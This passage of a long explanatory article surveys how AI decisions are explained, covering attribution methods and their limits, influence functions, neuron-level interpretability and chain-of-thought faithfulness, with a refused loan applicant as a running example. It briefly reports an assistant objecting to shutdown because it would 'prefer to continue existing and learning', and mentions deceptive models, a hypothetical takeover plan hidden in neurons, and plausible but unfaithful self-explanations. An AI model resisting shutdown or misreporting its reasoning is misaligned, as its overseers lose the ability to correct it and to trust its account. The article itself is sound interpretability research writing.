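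Nguyen measured this on 120 general-knowledge questions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each token as the input changes gradually from blank to its real value. The model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the credit for the next token, and the question received 25 percent. The question had also shaped those earlier words, so its smaller share doesn't show that it mattered less. If a summary contains an invented fact, one kind of attribution may point to the way the model continues its own text and another to a confusing passage in the source document, and these problems have different remedies. Nguyen therefore wants anyone reporting an attribution to state which number it explains, what it holds fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

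*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence on a model's answer through the text the model writes before answering. On mathematics problems, this improved faithfulness scores by an average of 16 percent over the same methods without the graph. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the approach would work for the far longer reasoning of current systems.

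A language model's output can also vary randomly, whereas Shapley's guarantees assume that the same input always gives the same result. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that some of these guarantees hold for language models only with certain implementations of the method. A lender that wants a repeatable explanation would first have to make the model's output consistent for the same input.

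### What a theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Google asked whether people can learn what they want to know from even a perfectly calculated SHAP explanation. They considered methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline examples. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature receives the share it would receive on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often recommend them for that reason.

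The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary over a range around its present value, and that the baseline examples include values outside that range. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the example with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell apart two behaviours near one example, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of approval, and decides by applying some rule to the SHAP values alone. The rule has two success rates, one for how often it recognises each behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the rates a user can guarantee across all models in the family add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin, with 0.5 for each behaviour.

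The proof works by constructing counterexamples. Because the shares have to add up to a difference from the baseline, they depend on how the model treats inputs far away from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues could therefore fix any behaviour they liked near the applicant and then bend the model elsewhere until income received any share they liked. The two models of "not good" are a miniature version, with identical shares and different results once "not" is gone. (The theorem itself requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly cover words that are either present or absent.)

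Researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a value of zero does not necessarily mean that a feature has no effect. Nor does a positive value necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output.

They also checked whether ordinary trained networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They then tested how well attribution methods could find which way to change a feature and which features the model ignores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at inputs near the one being explained, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular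 data, but no method did well on images.

The result concerns guarantees across a whole family of models, so SHAP may still be right about a particular one, and these methods are exactly right for a scorecard or any other linear model. It also covers only specific methods and specific questions, so it does not show that nobody can ever explain a neural network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly, which can take many runs. In their example, to find out whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, a user needs roughly 20,000 runs and also has to know a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. Narrower questions, such as whether the missed payments decided one application, take only a few runs.

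*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the argument. Suppose that income and rent carry almost the same information about loan applicants. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate models, one that relies on income and one that relies on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it cannot be stable. Leaving the two features unranked would avoid this conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete. If a lender retrains its model every year, the "main reason" for identical refusals could therefore change without the model becoming better or worse.

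### When explanations disagree

People who use these tools had already noticed that they contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

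The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of top features that two explanations share. If two methods each list five reasons for a refusal and three are the same, their feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

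They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets.

| Data | Example of what they found |
|---|---|
| Defendants' records, 7 features | 10 of 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked features in partly opposite orders |
| News sentences | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Images, divided into regions | LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
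| Images, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and a similar method had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

On the tabular data, the methods disagreed about as much for a neural network as for a simple statistical model, or more. The text result comes from an older and much smaller kind of network than today's language models, so the figures may not apply to them. The pattern suggests that longer inputs and more complex models increase disagreement, but the image results show that the choice of feature matters at least as much.

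Krishna and colleagues also surveyed about 25 researchers and practitioners, showing them pairs of conflicting explanations and asking which they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. That same year, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP performed about as well as guessing on their tasks.

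Agreement between its methods should probably not reassure a lender much. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied several methods to patterns of activity inside language models and then measured what those patterns caused. The methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. In a separate test, Xie changed texts in known ways. The methods were quite good at locating an emotional signal he had added, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they scored 0.52 when he had removed one. This weakness is worrying for applicants who were rejected because their application lacked something.

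### Tracing an answer to the training data

An output can also be explained by tracing it to the training data. If a language model gives a surprising answer, a developer may want to know whether it copied a passage or combined many sources. Ideally, researchers would add or remove one training text, retrain the model and compare the answers. This is far too expensive for a large model, so they estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

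Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The largest earlier application had been to models of 300 million. Their estimate of the influence of a training text $z$ is:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

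Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer. $\nabla f(\theta)$ lists how much $f$ would change with a tiny change in each parameter. $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's error in predicting the text $z$, and $\nabla L$ is the corresponding list for that error. $G$ is a large table of how strongly the model's predictions change when parameters change together. $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable, and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The raised $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the lists can be multiplied, and the power −1 means the inverse of a matrix. Training on $z$ changes the parameters to reduce the error on $z$, and the formula estimates whether that change also makes the answer more likely.

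For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full matrix $G$ would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which represents each layer separately with much smaller matrices. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard method and orders of magnitude faster.

The remaining problem was the search. Comparing one answer with every training text would cost as much as training the model, or millions of dollars, and each further answer would cost the same again. The group tried two shortcuts. One was to preselect 10,000 texts that shared words with the question and answer, which costs little but misses texts related only in meaning. The other was to process many questions together and scan at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the training data.

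In one example, an AI assistant was told that it was about to be shut down and objected that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with this answer. One was an article on Israeli coalition politics that contained the phrase "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, followed by a story about a man close to death in a desert. In larger models, influence generally followed themes more than wording. This made the traces more informative in a way but also harder to check, because a shared theme is more open to dispute than a shared phrase.

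No single text accounted for an answer. Influence values above 0.1 were rare, and a value of 0.1 means that one more copy of a text would make the whole answer about 11 percent more likely. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 percent of texts supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Because the answers drew on so many examples, an accurate list of sources would be extremely long. Strangely, the method showed a noticeable influence only for texts in which the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer.

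Grosse and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their estimates. Influence functions describe small adjustments around the finished model and do not reliably predict what retraining would do. The study covered only one type of layer, and the models it examined had not yet been trained as assistants and were smaller than the model that gave the answers. The traces therefore help to explain how a model became able to produce a response, but not why an assistant gave that response rather than another. For the refused loan applicant, such a trace might show which texts taught the model to treat missed payments as a warning, but not how much missed payments counted in her case.

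Others have worked on some of these gaps. *Usable XAI* (2024) rebuilt the method for openly available models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extended it to models trained in more than one stage. It also tested the effect of leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues had done. In a tiny model of about 1.6 million parameters, this lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52, which the paper considers acceptable given the computation saved.

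Methods that trace an output to the training data require access to that data, which is often unknown or inaccessible, as *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) notes. They also need the model's parameters. A lender that rents a model through an online service has neither, so only the provider could run the search, and the lender would have to trust the result.

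## Can researchers read the reasons from inside the network?

A provider that holds a model's parameters can trace an answer back to the prompt or the training data. It can also record every number the network computes to produce the answer, change any of them and rerun the rest of the calculation. But a large model computes millions of numbers for each word it writes, and none of them has a label. Finding out what they stand for is a large part of mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow.

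### Why one neuron can have several jobs

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and turns the total into a single number, its activation. If every neuron stood for one concept, reading a network would be tedious but simple, because listing the active neurons would also list the concepts in use. Researchers found some neurons like this in the 2010s. Barez and colleagues mention ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

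Many other neurons seemed to respond to things that had nothing in common. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For several years their main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons, with the patterns overlapping.

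*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two neurons. Three facts about a loan applicant work just as well:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| Short address history | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Low income | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn as arrows, the three patterns point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. Neuron 1 changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it. The next layer can still recover each concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pattern, adding the results and setting any negative sum to zero. If the file contains only missed payments, the neurons hold (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. These become 1, 0 and 0, which matches the file exactly.

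If the file contains missed payments and a short address history, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers the right two concepts at half strength. If all three concepts are present, their patterns cancel out, the neurons hold (0, 0), and the network recovers none of them.

Superposition therefore works well only if few of the stored concepts occur at the same time. Language mostly meets this condition, since hardly any passage is about Hebrew grammar, DNA and mortgage law at once. Wider layers can also store more concepts. A layer can hold only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a network can suppress the slight interference between them, though this makes the recovered values a little too small. But if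 whatever reads the layer can only multiply and add, without a step like setting negatives to zero, the necessary width grows almost with the square of the number of concepts present at once.

A team at Anthropic showed that networks learn to do this by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it trained tiny networks of the form

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

Here $f$ lists the strengths of the concepts, and the matrix $W$ compresses them into a smaller number of neurons, $x$. The network then computes $f'$, an approximation of the original list, using the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, a learned offset $b$, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As the concepts became rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same neurons, arranging the patterns in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The team warned that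 it was "very unclear" how much of this applied to real networks.

### Separating the concepts again

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations $h$ of one layer, and train the autoencoder on these recordings without changing the language model. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it computes

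$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The first step turns the activations into a longer list $z$, with one entry for each "feature", the field's word for a candidate concept. (Here $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU.) The second step uses the features to rebuild the original activations as $\hat{h}$. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what the autoencoder learns. In its most common form, training minimises

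$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty.

The penalty matters because reconstruction alone cannot determine which concepts are present. In the two-neuron layer, one unit of "missed payments" rebuilds (1, 0) perfectly, but so do two units of "missed payments" plus one each of the other two concepts. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first answer and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the strength slightly too low. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the objective is lowest when "missed payments" has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

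After training, the features still have no names. Somebody has to look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what they share, or boost the feature and see how the model's output changes.

### GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried labelling neurons directly, without separating them. Nick Cammarata started the project, which OpenAI published in May 2023 as *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It covered all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. People had previously labelled neurons by hand, which was not feasible for a model with billions of parameters.

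The method had three steps. First, GPT-4 read passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). Next, GPT-4 received only that explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, software compared the predictions with the real activations and gave a perfect match a score of 1.

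Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. More capable models also wrote better explanations, though humans still wrote better ones than GPT-4. But the technique worked poorly when the model being explained was larger, possibly because the later layers of larger models are harder to explain.

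Even a high score showed only that a description matched when a neuron was active, not what the neuron did in the model. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be causing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Outside researchers then tested the descriptions more strictly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their descriptions.

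### One skill in a 70-billion-parameter model

Two months later, researchers at Google DeepMind studied one narrow skill in a large model, rather than labelling every part of a small one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Earlier work of this kind had mostly used much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

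The skill was answering multiple-choice questions by letter. A model that knows the answer still has to work out whether it is A, B, C or D, and smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this:

| Parameters | Correct when choosing a letter | Correct when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would get 25 percent of the questions right. The 7-billion-parameter model apparently encoded some answers but could not match them to letters. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla found the letter, not how it recalled the facts.

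Chinchilla has 5,200 components across 80 layers, each with a block of neurons and 64 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers first measured how much each component directly raised the probability of the correct letter, averaged over 128 questions. Forty-five components accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect.

They then tested these components with activation patching. Suppose the answer to one question is B and the answer to another is D. They ran the model on the first question but replaced a component's output with its output from the second. If the model moved towards D, the component carried information about the correct letter. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the second question.

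The most interesting of the 45 heads were a group the researchers named "correct letter" heads. Other heads earlier in the network carried information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads seemed to use this information to find the matching item in the list, as if searching for "the second item", and then raised the probability of that item's letter. This account is close to what people want from a mechanistic explanation, and the researchers wrote it out as a short computer program.

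This was only partly true. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified account of the heads recovered only between a third and a half of the performance. The heads evidently combined general information about position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers could not say how the model would treat a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The work was also "labour intensive", and it explained only the last steps of a simple skill.

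### From small networks to Claude

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that features were easier to interpret than what comparable methods produced, and that training the autoencoders took orders of magnitude less computation than training the language models. It described the work's ambition as listing all of a model's features to guarantee that the model would not do anything dangerous, such as deceive its users.

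In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model people were using for real work. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) reports that the features ranged from immunology and coding errors to deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers boosted features to confirm that they affected the model's behaviour. For a day, the public could talk to a version of Claude that mentioned the bridge in every reply because its bridge feature had been turned up. Labelling also became inexpensive. By October 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had described every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

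The features were less tidy than they first looked. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature labeled "God" that might also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams found different sets of features in the same model. Barez and colleagues list other faults, including features that are never active, duplicates, and sets of features that change when researchers repeat the training from another random start. The usual summary scores often do not show whether an autoencoder has found something the language model learned, because autoencoders can also score well on networks with random parameters. The features were also not especially useful. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay from Stanford University, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse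 than even simple methods on AxBench, a test of how well researchers can detect and control concepts in a model.

A list of features also shows little about how a model combines them. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by applying circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what the model's blocks of neurons compute instead of only reconstructing their activations. Researchers can then trace how features influence one another and graph the steps from prompt to answer. For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin.

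Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from these graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed several hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The transcoders also only approximate the original network, so the graph omits whatever they fail to reproduce. A loan file with pages of correspondence would have been well beyond what Anthropic could trace by hand in 2025.

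### Back to neurons in 2026

In 2026, some researchers returned to studying neurons directly. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons could be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not need the autoencoder and could avoid its faults.

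Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and most of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shape, which cats' faces and car fronts share. He calls the usual pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one thing and adds related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron has two "poles" because its activation can be positive or negative. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job and another 7 percent or so had two related jobs. He did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

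Cammarata also went back to GPT-2. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons now appear to have one main meaning, whereas the OpenAI project had found 1.7 percent interpretable. The model had not changed, so the low figure from 2023 must partly reflect the tools of the time. But the standard had changed too, since the 2023 score required a short description to predict a neuron's activations, whereas the new figure depends on what a researcher counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata counts too generously, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against treating 1.7 and 90 percent as directly comparable.

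A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used harder tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen blocks increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, texts that activate a neuron from random texts.

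In their best test, Tigges and colleagues measured causal effects, not just correlation. They switched a neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The descriptions therefore contain much of the information that the rest of the network uses from the neuron, which OpenAI's 2023 scores did not measure. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

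Looking at what a neuron contributes, as well as what activates it, can explain why it responds to seemingly unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which were related to the fact.

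Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that understanding some of what each neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture. He imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could, together with one for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. The same problem applies to the loan. A provider might find the neurons that respond to missed payments, switch them off and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. The result would be strong evidence about that factor, but it would not rule out that the applicant's informal writing had also counted against her through a combination of neurons that nobody had thought to test.

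In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for checking whether models had really unlearned hazardous knowledge. Most of the tested unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily have missed.

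### Is size to blame?

OpenAI found that its labels got worse on larger models, but a comparison of image models from the same year suggests that size does not cause opacity. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) hoped that larger models might be easier to interpret, because fewer concepts would have to share neurons in a network with more of them.

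The researchers chose nine models with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters and sampled about 84 neurons or similar units from each. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and none of the models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. People did slightly worse on the newest designs. The 80 percent figure also overstates how readable all the models are, since it comes from the most extreme images. When the researchers made the test slightly harder for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply.

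These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could recognise what strongly activates a unit, while OpenAI tested whether a sentence could predict a neuron's activations on text. The largest image model was also tiny compared with language models. Still, the results together suggest that size alone is a poor explanation for how interpretable neurons are. OpenAI suspected that the later layers were the problem, and larger models have more layers. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model also known as GoogLeNet. After he improved the model's design without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

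He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small ones had a single neuron for cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is the closest anyone has come to changing size while keeping the task fixed, though it is one researcher's informal report on image models. The result suggests that adding neurons can make each one more specific and therefore easier to recognise.

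Size has a clearer effect on how much there is to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 language models had to keep on a given token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 39 hours to read the neurons behind one token in the smallest model and nearly 800 hours in the largest.

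The increase ranged across model families from 20-fold in Gemma 3 to 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite models, which cover a narrower range of sizes. The study also qualifies Goodfire's result, because Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active block of neurons out of their count. Including it raises the share their rule keeps from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. These numbers describe what a model needs to predict text in general, but a narrow question may involve far fewer parts, as with the 45 components in Chinchilla.

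Breadth of behaviour is a separate difficulty that usually grows with size, because a larger language model can do things a smaller one can't. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, could not have studied multiple-choice question answering in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which lacked the skill. But size may not have been the cause. They suspected that the skill appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is difficult for a network.

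Breadth does not seem to make individual neurons less readable either. Zimmermann and colleagues compared two pairs of image models. The models in each pair shared a design, but one was trained on about 1 million labelled photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. People understood the units about equally well overall, although broad training seemed to make later layers easier to read and earlier ones harder. Breadth does add more behaviours to explain. The owner of a hypothetical credit model with 70 billion parameters would have one kind of decision to explain, while the owner of a general model of the same size would have to repeat something like the Chinchilla study for every skill that matters.

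### Temporary or permanent?

Tan and Liu (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models* that better tools will not remove the difficulty. Their argument has three parts and includes no experiments.

The first barrier researchers face is scale. A model with a trillion parameters can be in an effectively unlimited number of states, and no human vocabulary can cover them all. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model. Using a larger model to do the explaining, as OpenAI did, doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to explain the larger model.

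This seems right about complete explanations that a person could hold in mind, but it proves less about specific questions. The scorecard applicant does not need to understand every state of the lender's computer. The regress is also less serious than it sounds, since people can test an explanation without understanding what produced it. Tigges and colleagues checked their agents' descriptions against what the neurons did, and that test would work equally well for descriptions from any source. Automation may also be unavoidable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls human labour the field's most pressing bottleneck and says that using models to interpret models is probably the only route to full transparency for trillion-parameter systems.

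The second barrier is sensitivity. Small changes in wording can produce different answers, and two training runs on the same data can produce different internal representations. Tan and Liu point to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. They doubt that one fixed explanation can capture such unstable behaviour. The evidence partly supports them. The Chinchilla explanation became much less accurate when the letters changed, and Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often failed on another. But instability mainly limits how far an explanation generalises. A researcher who patches activations during one run of the model is still testing what happened in that run, even if the model might have behaved differently with other wording.

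Tan and Liu's third barrier is that nobody can trace a behaviour back to the training data, because each example's influence depends on everything the model learned before and after it. Influence functions give only rough estimates of that influence, but explaining where a mechanism came from is a different task from explaining what it does. A lender can tell an applicant that missed payments lowered her score by 90 points without knowing which past borrowers led its statisticians to choose 90.

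They conclude that trust should rest more on extensive testing, known limitations and monitoring than on understanding how the models work. That may be sensible policy even if the barriers are temporary, because people are using these models now.

Other researchers have doubted that full understanding is possible. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and an adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret neural networks fully. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that he placed more hope in systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret. Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's work in this area, has said that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something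 Grown*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. In an essay published in April 2025, the same month as Tan and Liu's paper, he treated the problem as solvable and set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Two leading laboratories have since narrowed their aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of its models fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

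One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers have a more urgent need to inspect the activations themselves. The teams still expect to answer specific questions about particular incidents, so the change doesn't mean they agree with Tan and Liu. Cammarata thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts people care about most, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

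## Can a language model explain itself?

Reading a network's neurons requires access to its parameters and a great deal of work, but anyone who uses a language model can ask it why it gave an answer. Singh and colleagues thought this could make explanation far more ambitious. With a map of important words, a user gets the answer to one fixed question, whereas a user of a language model can ask "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" and then question the reply. In interviews they cite, decision-makers such as doctors and policymakers strongly preferred explanations given as a dialogue.

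If the refused loan applicant asked the lender's model for a reason in this way, it would probably cite her missed payments. It might well cite them even if her informal writing had been the deciding factor, because missed payments are the reason people usually give for refusing a loan. A model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process checks the explanation against the computation behind the decision. The explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful, a doubt the Stanford group had already raised about fluent self-explanations in 2021.

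### Before or after the answer

If a user asks a language model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. At best it is an accurate report of how the model reached the answer, and Singh and colleagues warn that such explanations are especially prone to being made up.

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and this text becomes part of the model's input, so it can shape the answer. Users originally obtained a chain of thought by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", which often made answers more accurate.

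*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an imaginary country where 30 percent of people own a television, and 24 percent of those people own at least four. The model writes that 24 percent of 30 percent is 7.2 percent, then picks that option from a list. If it needed the multiplication to find the option, the text records part of how it reached the answer. But the text would look the same if the model had chosen the option before writing anything, in which case the written steps played no part in the choice.

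Many researchers nevertheless treated readable steps as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret models. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

### Two experiments from 2023

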